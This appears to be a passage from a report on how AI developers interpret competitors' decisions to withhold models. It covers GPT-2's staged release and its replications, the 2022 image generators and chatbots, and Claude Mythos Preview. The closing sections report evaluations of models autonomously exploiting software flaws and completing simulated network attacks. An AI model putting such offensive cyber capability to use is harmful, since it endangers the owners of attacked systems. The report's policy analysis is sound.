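An AI laboratory might also wait for a competitor to release a similar model first, so that it can learn how people misuse such a model, which safeguards fail and how governments respond. Unlike an oil company, which usually keeps its tract while it waits, a laboratory may lose customers. Waiting to learn is therefore a more plausible explanation for restraint when the laboratory has little to gain from being first, or when it expects a competitor to release soon.

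How a company reacts after another goes ahead can help to show why it held back. A company that was only waiting for information should move soon after another company gets a good result, while one with worrying evidence of its own should need more persuading. This test comes too late for the first laboratory to release, which has to decide while the others' motives are still unclear.

### Competitors' failed drug trials

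When a drug company abandons a drug, its competitors have one fewer rival, which makes their own projects more valuable. But if their drugs work in the same way, they also learn that the approach may not work or may be unsafe.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, separated these effects using 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Each project was one drug tested for one disease. Krieger compared projects whose competitors had recently failed with other projects for the same disease that had been in phase II for the same length of time.

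Companies were 109% more likely to abandon their own project in the two quarters after a competitor abandoned a drug for the same disease that worked in the same way. If the competitor's drug worked in the same way but was for a different disease, the increase was 17%. If it was for the same disease but worked differently, there was no significant change on average. Companies were therefore responding to evidence about the science, and that evidence outweighed the benefit of having one fewer rival.

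Most projects continued even where the effect was largest. On average, companies abandoned about 1.2% of projects each quarter. Doubling that rate would raise the share abandoned within six months from 2.4% to about 5%. Continuing most projects may have been sensible, since drugs that act on the same target can still differ in their effects, but the data don't show whether the companies reacted too much or too little.

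Companies were no more likely than usual to abandon a project in the three quarters before a close competitor's announcement, and the increase came almost entirely in the six months after it. Two similar drugs might fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, without either company learning from the other, but this timing makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

Companies rarely say publicly that they stopped a drug trial because a competitor's drug failed, but some have. In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks the enzyme IDO, had failed in a trial. NewLink Genetics then stopped a skin cancer trial of its own IDO drug and cited the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of another IDO drug, citing new data about the same biological pathway.

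How much companies reacted depended on what else they knew. Companies with projects in phase III, the final stage of trials, did not react noticeably to failures in phase II, probably because they already had better evidence of their own. When a drug for a different disease failed, companies with few competitors still testing the same approach were about 85% more likely to abandon their projects, while those with many hardly reacted. Krieger suggests that these companies may have been waiting for more results, or may have taken their competitors' persistence as a good sign.

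An abandoned trial is much stronger evidence against a drug than inaction is. The company had to believe in the drug enough to pay for human trials, and it usually gave up after seeing results. Most clinical trial failures are due to safety problems or a lack of effect. A company that never tested a similar drug might have lacked money or interest, or might not have thought of it.

Companies also stop work on many drug projects without announcing it. Of the projects Krieger could follow for long enough, companies officially ended 37% and moved 20% on to phase III. The rest had done neither after eight years, and many showed no sign of activity for long periods. A competitor cannot easily tell whether such a project failed, ran out of money or is still going. An AI model that a laboratory has quietly shelved is more like one of these projects than like a failed trial.

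### Which conditions hold for AI releases

Patients and drug companies learned from other people's refusals, which were fairly easy to interpret. They knew the others could have gone ahead, there were few likely reasons for stopping, and someone eventually found out how at least some of the decisions turned out. None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, so they can't show how much each one matters. Still, the drilling example shows that inaction is weak evidence when there is another good reason to wait.

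The ability to act was clearest in the lung queue, where patients who could not have a transplant at that moment could drop out at the provisional stage. In drug development, companies register their trials publicly, so competitors know which drugs have reached human testing. AI laboratories have no public register of finished but unreleased models, so they cannot be sure that a competitor was able to release a model unless it says so or gives some users access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

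AI laboratories also have many more reasons to hold back than a drug company whose trial has failed. They may be short of computing power, for example, or want to keep a technique secret. The condition that there are few likely reasons is therefore only partly met, and mostly when a competitor publishes its test results along with its decision.

Outcomes are the hardest evidence to get. A completed trial shows whether a drug worked in the patients who took it, and a well shows whether there is oil. Hospitals can follow the organs they transplant, but nobody finds out how a discarded kidney would have performed. In the British data, organs that centres accepted after others had refused them did almost as well over three years as other organs with the same measured risk. The earlier refusals may still have been right, because the later centres may have accepted only the organs that looked best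 to them.

Likewise, no one learns what a withheld AI model would have done. If a laboratory publishes a model's weights, others can watch for harm, although they may struggle to trace a particular attack to that model. Restricted access falls in between, since partners can report what the model did when they used it. But vetted partners are less likely to misuse a model, so a good result with them is weak evidence that a general release would be safe.

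## GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fluently for several paragraphs, and said it would not publish the full version. It immediately gave its reasons in public. It also described the model in enough detail for others to try to build their own, and several groups did so within months. Each group had to decide what to infer from OpenAI's restraint, and two student projects reached opposite decisions and explained them publicly.

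### A release in four stages

GPT-2 learned to write by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and abusive social media posts. It published the weights of a version less than a tenth the size, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

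OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also said that some researchers could already reproduce and publish the work. By holding back, it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws partly on interviews with those involved. A senior OpenAI employee recalled generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop at an airport and being startled by how good it was. But the employee also said the decision to hold back GPT-2 was partly symbolic, because OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to caution before models became really dangerous, even if starting so early would seem "like a big joke".

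A competitor also influenced the decision. In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related model and mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for it. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish such work in the usual way rather than hold it back, and wanted to shape the discussion first.

OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. In the meantime it gave four outside research groups restricted access to the larger versions, so they could study misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text.

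### Danger, precedent or publicity

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction the day after the announcement. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, reported that academics in the field were mostly hostile. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back only to generate publicity.

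Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, because showing that something is possible is often the hardest step. He was unsure whether OpenAI should have published the model. He estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, so society would have at least a couple of months to prepare. But a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily spend $100,000, a sum beyond the means of many people who might defend against it.

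The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Shevlane points out that a laboratory in this position has trouble avoiding suspicion, because calling a model newly dangerous also implies that it is newly impressive. Claude Mythos Preview met the same suspicion in 2026.

An outsider's best response depended on why OpenAI had withheld GPT-2. A company seeking publicity or trying to set a precedent might well withhold a fairly harmless model. OpenAI said it was worried about the model and also wanted to set a precedent, and it admitted that it might be wrong. Outsiders should therefore have become somewhat more worried about GPT-2 when OpenAI withheld it, but not much more. The evidence behind the decision was more informative than the decision itself, but OpenAI published little of it at first.

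### Leahy announces a release, then withdraws it

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June 2019 that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he would publish the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Google provided most of the computing for free through a programme for researchers, and Leahy valued it at around $43,000.

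He told Shevlane that he had at first assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also made the project more attractive to him, since it was "much cooler to do something scary". OpenAI's restraint therefore gave at least one person an extra reason to rebuild the model, a drawback the simple models of the unilateralist's curse leave out.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he made his announcement, and by the next day he was on a call with policy head Jack Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark gave him details that were not in OpenAI's announcement, for example about Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy became somewhat more worried about the model but still leaned towards publishing it.

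Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe. Shlegeris said he didn't think publishing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, but he argued that laboratories would rush to release later, more dangerous systems if researchers who delayed a release could expect others to mock or undercut them. Leahy agreed immediately. He also did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm. On 13 June he announced that he would keep the model to himself.

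Leahy shared his reasoning before acting, then deferred in action while keeping his own opinion. These were two of the three remedies that Bostrom and his co-authors proposed for the unilateralist's curse. He still thought OpenAI was probably too worried about GPT-2, and he deferred to make it easier for researchers to be cautious in future, not because he expected the group to be right. Anyone who took his restraint as a sign that GPT-2 was dangerous would have misread it.

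The copy was also poor. In *Addendum*, Leahy admitted that he had evaluated it badly, for example by letting test data mix with training data. Better tests, done with OpenAI's help, measured how well each model predicted the next word, with lower scores better. On one, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's copy scored 109.5. He thought his copy was probably less dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because publishing it would have undermined his message.

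Leahy and the public therefore lost very little when he deferred, so his decision is weak evidence that researchers would do the same with a valuable model. But he didn't defer because the copy was poor. He wrote in a comment that discovering the problem had, if anything, made him more inclined to publish, because there was less to fear. His mistake also shows how hard it can be to count the developers who are able to release something, since he and many of his readers believed for a week that he was one of them.

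### Gokaslan and Cohen publish their copy

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen put their own full-size copy online. They had just finished master's degrees at Brown University. Brook (2025) writes in *AI's Robin Hood* that they did it to prove a point.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, made two main arguments. The first was that replication was easy, because two students with no experience of language modelling had managed it with about $50,000 worth of computing, which meant many others could too. The second was that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by such models.

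The $50,000 was the cost of only one training run. Shevlane reports that the students trained ten models with about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to help, because researchers who built such models on its chips would probably keep using those chips. But the Google team asked the students to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention.

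This copy generally scored slightly worse on tests than the full GPT-2 but better than the version OpenAI had just published.

Gokaslan and Cohen had more information than Leahy had in June. The magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had just released evidence that a smaller version of GPT-2 was about as good as the full one at writing fake news. Gokaslan and Cohen concluded that their copy would add little danger. They were estimating what is now often called marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what is already available from other sources. A later survey, which OpenAI published in November, supported their conclusion. People rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one.

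Their argument about detection was weaker. In OpenAI's final report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) agreed that published models can help defenders, but pointed out that they also help attackers. OpenAI's detector, which identified about 95% of the full model's output, was built on a different model that doesn't generate text. Researchers could also train detectors without the weights of the full GPT-2, because OpenAI had published a large sample of the model's output in May. But training the model further on, say, extremist writing makes its output harder to detect, and researchers did need the weights to study what an attacker could do that way.

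The students never heard the argument that had persuaded Leahy. They had emailed the GPT-2 paper's lead author and received no reply. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the researcher got a lot of email and that the company had advertised a separate address for such discussions. We can't know whether a conversation would have changed the students' minds, but they and Leahy may have acted differently partly because of who received their messages, as well as because of different views about AI.

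### Why other groups held back

Shortly before Gokaslan and Cohen published their model, OpenAI said that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. This would have been a serious warning if each group had independently judged publication to be harmful. Shevlane collected the reasons that several developers of similar models gave for their release decisions, or that others attributed to them.

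| Developer | What it did in 2019 | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | Gave its largest model only to researchers who asked, from May; published it in September | At first, to avoid upsetting colleagues who were worried; later, because similar models were already public |
| Hugging Face | Said in May that it would not publish a larger model until OpenAI did | Fairness to OpenAI, whose work it had built on, and an expectation that OpenAI would publish soon |
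| AI21 Labs | Published only a model equivalent in size to those already available | Respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the risk |
| NVIDIA | Published the code for a much larger model in August, but not the weights | Avoiding bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee |
| Salesforce | Published the weights of a slightly larger model in September | Reproducibility, helping defenders, and doubts about voluntary moratoriums |

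No developer that held back is known to have done so because its own tests had revealed a danger. Two of them thought OpenAI was exaggerating. AI21 wrote that the risk of fake news was "overemphasized". Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, thought it was more dangerous to keep such models from researchers, who needed them to develop defences. Grover was built to write fake news, and Zellers believed a detector based on the same model was a good enough defence for now. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), he suggested that peer reviewers could vote on whether to publish a model's weights.

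This resembles the cascades among transplant hospitals, except that Zellers and AI21 followed OpenAI's lead while saying they disagreed with it. Counting the cautious developers in August 2019 would have made an observer more worried about GPT-2, even though reading what those developers had written would probably have had the opposite effect.

### If someone else will publish anyway

Gokaslan and Cohen's first argument, which any replicator can use, is that one person's restraint achieves little if many others can build the same thing, because somebody will publish it.

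Suppose that publishing a model would do 10 units of harm if nobody else published a similar one, and no extra harm if somebody else did. Publishing also brings 2 units of benefit whatever others do, such as credit for the work. If there is a 90% chance that someone else will publish, the expected harm is only 1 unit, so publishing seems worthwhile. Only five other groups are needed to reach 90% if each has an independent 37% chance of publishing.

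On this argument, the expected harm is smaller but still a harm, so without the 2 extra units of benefit the replicator should still hold back. The calculation also assumes that the harm would be 10 units in the decisive case, where everyone else refrains. If the others would refrain only because they had seen something worrying, the harm in that case might be 20 units. The expected harm would then be 2 units, which cancels the benefit.

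The groups' decisions were not independent in 2019 either. Hugging Face was explicitly waiting for OpenAI, and AI21 was following OpenAI's policy, so several groups were likely to hold back together. If that lowered the chance of another release to 50%, the expected harm would be 5 units even on the original estimate, and publishing would be a mistake.

Acting on the prediction can also help make it true. When the Grover team published its largest model in September, it explained that several other large models were already public and one more would do little harm. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 was one of the few comparable models available by then, so their release may well have contributed to that decision.

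The students were right that others would publish. Salesforce did so the following month, and its model was easier to steer towards a particular style, such as posts from a forum about conspiracy theories. The students had therefore made such a model available only a few weeks sooner, which also means they would have lost little by waiting. Two days before their release, OpenAI had said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless it found evidence of misuse or its partners discovered a problem.

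OpenAI's restraint had some effect. Shevlane estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2, somewhat longer than the minimum Howard predicted. The delay depended on the groups that chose to go along with OpenAI, including some that thought OpenAI was wrong.

### What moved OpenAI's own decision

As early as May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that many people could already train a similar system and that this had influenced its decision. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that withholding the full model could no longer keep it from others, because a determined group could rebuild it from OpenAI's description.

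OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing the full model were mostly about its effects. People had found good uses for the smaller versions, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar. OpenAI had watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but little sign that those involved had the skill to do it. It could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe. Another reason was that survey respondents found the full model's text only slightly more convincing than that of the version already public.

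OpenAI acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan in order to complete a test of staged release. The senior employee Shevlane interviewed admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

Solaiman and colleagues also listed other groups' "cautious approaches to publications" among the reasons OpenAI felt confident enough to publish. In the auction models, competitors' restraint is a reason to be more cautious, but OpenAI found it reassuring. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the other groups had mostly been following OpenAI. Their restraint was therefore little evidence about the danger of GPT-2, but better evidence that researchers would cooperate when someone raised a concern.

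OpenAI also found that laboratories knew little about each other. Before the announcement, it was unsure whether others would soon build and publish similar models, and afterwards it was still "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". Solaiman and her co-authors recommended setting up ways for AI organisations to talk before publication, because the effect of one group's decision often depends on what the others decide.

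### Later judgements

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that publishes large language models. EleutherAI has argued that trying to keep such models from bad actors is futile, since many well-funded organisations can build them, and has cited Leahy's writing against delaying releases. Leahy had deferred to OpenAI in 2019 without being persuaded that withholding language models would protect the public.

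Gokaslan came to see the training data as an important legacy of the project. In Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), he called it "a de facto industry standard" and said this was because OpenAI had never released its own. The students could have published the dataset without the model's weights, so the dataset's usefulness doesn't by itself justify releasing both.

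Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the episode in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that well-founded forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but that "we have a poor record" of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. Clark saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies, and he warned that governments rarely give back powers they gain. He still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread and capabilities of AI. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

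If Clark is right, a laboratory's decision to hold back a model may be better evidence that models of that kind will eventually cause harm than that this one would cause harm now.

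## Image generators and chatbots, 2022

In 2022, three years after GPT-2, several companies held back image generators or chatbots, or limited who could use them. Competitors then released similar products to the public, and within months most of the cautious companies had widened access or released products of their own. There is little sign that seeing others hold back made developers more cautious in 2022, as in theory it should have. The clearest influence was the effect of public releases on companies that had held back.

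### Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

An image generator makes pictures from a written description. Three developers built generators with similar abilities within a few months of each other but made very different decisions about access.

| Date in 2022 | Developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI | Previews DALL-E 2 to a small group of artists, researchers and other trusted users |
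| May | OpenAI | Begins admitting up to 1,000 more people a week |
| May | Google | Describes Imagen in a paper but releases no code or public demonstration |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Begins inviting a million people from its waiting list |
| Second week of August | Stability AI | Offers Stable Diffusion to researchers |
| 22 August | Stability AI | Publishes the weights for anyone to download |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Opens DALL-E 2 to anyone who signs up |

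Google withheld Imagen even though people preferred its pictures to DALL-E 2's, as Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They gave several reasons for the decision. People could use such a model for harassment or misinformation. An audit of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that Google had used in training, had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In Google's preliminary tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

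OpenAI gave people access to DALL·E 2 gradually so that it could learn from how they used it. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations of its rules, or at most about 15 images in 100,000. But these users were subject to OpenAI's filters and could lose their accounts, so the figure was weak evidence of what people would do if they had the model's weights.

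Stability AI, a startup, supplied the computing power for Stable Diffusion. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and the software included a filter that they could adjust. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) saw one crucial difference from DALL-E: "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home.

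Stability AI had planned to release Stable Diffusion only to researchers at first. *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (ETCentric, August 2022) put their number at just over a thousand. But someone leaked the weights a few days before the public release, according to *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* (Casper, Christoffersen and Yew). After that, OpenAI and Google could no longer keep such a tool from the public by holding back their own. The unilateralist's curse predicts this pattern, although the pattern alone doesn't show that the release was a mistake.

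### How Stability AI explained its rivals' caution

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited DALL-E 2 and Imagen with providing insights and called the field "cooperative". It didn't mention that OpenAI and Google were restricting access to those models.

The best evidence of how Stability AI interpreted its competitors' restraint is an interview with its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, published in November as Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*. Asked whether the ethical concerns that had led others to keep models closed had any merit, Mostaque called them "a valid point of view", but thought the companies were mainly trying to avoid the worst outcome for themselves, in which something goes wrong and "my company could get blown up". He also considered GPT-2 a false alarm, because others had published similar models and the world hadn't ended.

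Mostaque was at least right to ask why the others held back. If they were protecting themselves, their restraint was weak evidence of danger to the public. He gave no numbers, but the opening example shows how much the reason matters. The laboratory's estimate of the chance of harm rose from 25% to 47% because its competitor held back in only 30% of harmless cases. If the competitor held back in 70% of them, the estimate should rise only to 28%.

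However, Google had given reasons that had nothing to do with protecting Google, and one of them applied directly to Stable Diffusion, whose main training images came from a later LAION collection. Stability AI could have checked that concern without guessing at anyone's motives. GPT-2 was also only one case, and a false alarm about text is limited evidence about images. Mostaque was speaking after the release, so he may have been defending a decision he had made for other reasons.

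Stability AI later became more cautious, apparently because of criticism and staff discomfort rather than its rivals' restraint. Mostaque said that some staff were uncomfortable after the release because people could use the model to make sexual images, and that the company decided not to release any more models of that kind itself. In November it removed sexual images from the training data for version 2. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version also made it harder to generate pictures of celebrities, and that the company was responding to criticism of earlier versions.

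Others saw the restraint as a commercial opening. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* argued that Mostaque had "learned from OpenAI's mistakes", meaning the closed trial of DALL-E 2. Craiyon, a cruder image generator that anyone could use, had already gone viral, and people wanted to make their own pictures instead of looking at other people's.

### Was OpenAI following Stability AI?

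OpenAI had already started admitting people to DALL·E faster a month before Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, so that release may not have caused OpenAI to drop its waiting list 37 days later. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI's July announcement, said the company would admit a million people over the coming weeks, which would have taken 19 years at the earlier rate of 1,000 a week. OpenAI also began charging for extra images.

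OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributed the final step, removing the waitlist, to what OpenAI had learned from users. It cited stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and did not mention competitors. Stable Diffusion may have brought the date forward, but OpenAI was probably going to open DALL-E 2 before long anyway. OpenAI also kept the weights to itself, so although more people could use the model, they still had to use it on OpenAI's terms.

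Casper and colleagues think that OpenAI's precautions left a large gap. They knew of no clear case of anyone using DALL-E 2 to make particularly offensive pictures, so its safeguards seemed to work. But OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible and published many details of its method, and its report on the risks barely considered that others might copy the model. Calling Stable Diffusion a copycat is a little unfair, because it also built on its lead researchers' own earlier work. Still, OpenAI had already seen others copy GPT-2.

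### LaMDA, Claude and ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in 2021. It warned at the time that people could misuse the model and that LaMDA might repeat biased, hateful or misleading material. In August 2022 it let some members of the public try LaMDA, but only in structured demonstrations.

Quality may have been another reason to wait. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) includes an interview with the novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant based on LaMDA and found it impressive at first but then of little use. In early November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people to be able to produce material "en masse without any controls". He didn't think it would be responsible for Google to be "the people driving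 that".

Four weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT free to anyone with an internet connection. OpenAI declined to comment on comparisons with Google, so it is unclear whether it drew any conclusion from Google's caution. A rival's restraint is most informative when the rival knows something you don't. OpenAI may have had little to learn from Google's, because both companies knew about the main fault, chatbots' well-known tendency to make things up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon warned ChatGPT's users about this, and BGR quotes him as writing that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now".

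Anthropic had also been holding back a chatbot, the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research. It explained this in *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023. Unless OpenAI had heard about Claude privately, it could not have taken Anthropic's decision into account and would have known of only one cautious competitor when there were at least two.

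About a week after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked their managers whether the company was losing its edge. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which relied on CNBC's account of the meeting, reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean defended the slower approach. They said that a chatbot's mistakes could make people trust Google's other products less, and that a startup had less to lose. Dean also raised bias, toxicity and safety. Another Google executive, James Manyika, urged caution in public that December, saying that such technologies carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (quoted in Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

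By the start of February 2023, CNBC had reported that Google had asked one of its AI teams, in an internal memo, to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and began opening it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Anthropic began deploying Claude around the same time.

### Why the cautious companies changed course

A competitor's release can change a company's decision in three ways. The company may learn that the harm is smaller than it feared, its own release may now add less harm, or waiting may have become more expensive. Suppose a company counts harm to the public as fully as its own gains. Let H be the harm it expects if the public gets the technology, m the share of that harm that its own release would add, and B how much better off it would be releasing now than waiting. It releases if

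B > m × H

The company holds back when H is 10, m is 1 and B is 4. A rival's release could lead it to release too, by showing that H is really 3, cutting m to 0.3 or raising B to 12. Because the company releases in all three cases, one has to look at what it said and when it acted to tell which change led to its decision.

There is good evidence that OpenAI had become less worried about DALL-E 2. It had figures on misuse, and it widened access in steps as its safeguards improved. But it learned about the risks from its own users, not from watching Stability AI.

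There is much less evidence that Google had become less worried about chatbots. Two months was little time to learn what harm ChatGPT would do, and the fault Dean had complained about was still there after Bard's launch. In April, Pichai said, "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem", which is the tendency of models to state false things as if they were true (Murray 2023). In December, when ChatGPT was already popular, Pichai and Dean were still saying that mistakes would hurt Google more than they would hurt a startup. This makes it less likely that Google had seen people forgive ChatGPT's mistakes and concluded that its own reputation was safer than it had thought.

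Anthropic's explanation is the clearest case of a company deciding that its own release would add less. It did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it was wary even of demonstrating what its best models could do. It wrote that it had started releasing Claude once there was a smaller gap between the model and "the public state of the art". A release barely ahead of what people can already use gives competitors less to catch up with. But by Anthropic's own account some gap remained, so the release may still have added something. Anthropic also didn't name ChatGPT as the reason the gap had narrowed, and it had a commercial interest in entering a growing market.

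The same argument could apply to DALL-E 2, although OpenAI did not make it. Anyone who wanted to make abusive pictures could now use Stable Diffusion without OpenAI's filters. The argument works less well for Google's fears about its reputation, because Bard's errors would embarrass Google even if ChatGPT made errors too. Given Ghahramani's remark, it could still partly apply, since a company that doesn't want to be the one "driving" a technology may be willing to come second.

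The most convincing explanation for Google's behavior is that it had more and more to lose by waiting. Its employees were asking about competition, Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and adding its technology to Microsoft products, and the memo described the new work as a response to ChatGPT. Google's different reactions to the two releases support this explanation. Stable Diffusion had been public for more than two months when Ghahramani defended Google's restraint, and that November Google was still only demonstrating its image generators to journalists. If Google had mainly been waiting to see what harm others' releases did, or for its own release to matter less, Stable Diffusion should already have made it more willing to release Imagen. ChatGPT was a more obvious threat to search, and Google reacted within about two months. This is only one comparison, though, and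 companies can take longer than two months to prepare a product.

The threat may also have been smaller than Google thought. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that ChatGPT didn't seriously threaten Google's search business because its answers were too inaccurate, out of date and expensive to produce. But a company may hurry merely because it fears that waiting will hurt it.

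Google's release of Bard was therefore weak evidence that the company now thought chatbots were safe, just as its earlier restraint had been weak evidence of hidden dangers. Neither Google nor OpenAI had gone as far as Stability AI, which published its model's weights. In February 2023, Solaiman thought it was still unclear whether more open releases would push closed companies to change their approach.

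### What happened to the feared harms

Abusive images appeared within weeks. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were using Stable Diffusion to make realistic pornography, and Reddit had banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography under its rules against intimate images made without consent. Mostaque said, more cheerfully, that after ten weeks with the model, users of 4chan, a forum notorious for offensive posts, had mostly produced monsters that gave them nightmares.

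Some of the more serious misuse of chatbots came later. An article on Anthropic's 2026 change of safety policy, carried by the AI Now Institute, reported that people had used Claude in fraud schemes, to try to write malware and, more recently, to steal Mexican government data. They used later, more capable versions, so this misuse doesn't show that releasing the original Claude in spring 2022 would have done similar damage.

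The harm Anthropic had been trying to avoid, a faster race, came much sooner. Google was already moving staff onto a competing product about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

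## Claude Mythos Preview and the response of its rivals, 2026

In 2022 Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, before most people had heard of the company. In April 2026 it publicly held back a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published its reasons, test results and the names of its main partners. This gave rivals unusually good evidence about why a competitor was withholding a model. The chief executive of OpenAI, the closest rival, called the launch "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI also limited its own most permissive model to vetted users.

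### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs of the model's abilities had worried the company enough that it first spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour, which it had never done before. In later testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

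On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to let defenders find and fix flaws before anyone else had a similar tool. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

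A footnote in the 244-page system card states that Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The decision is therefore stronger evidence of what the company believed or wanted than following a rule would have been. In the announcement, Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

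Google was both Anthropic's competitor and its partner. It could try the model on its own software, under terms that limited use to cybersecurity, so it had less need to guess what Anthropic had seen.

### How far behind the rivals were

Anthropic estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with cyber skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute soon compared Mythos Preview with earlier models. Its main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and that no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected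 systems.

Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same test in 2 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. But Mythos had completed the test three times, and a difference of one success is almost no evidence about which model was better.

The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, Mythos Preview would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

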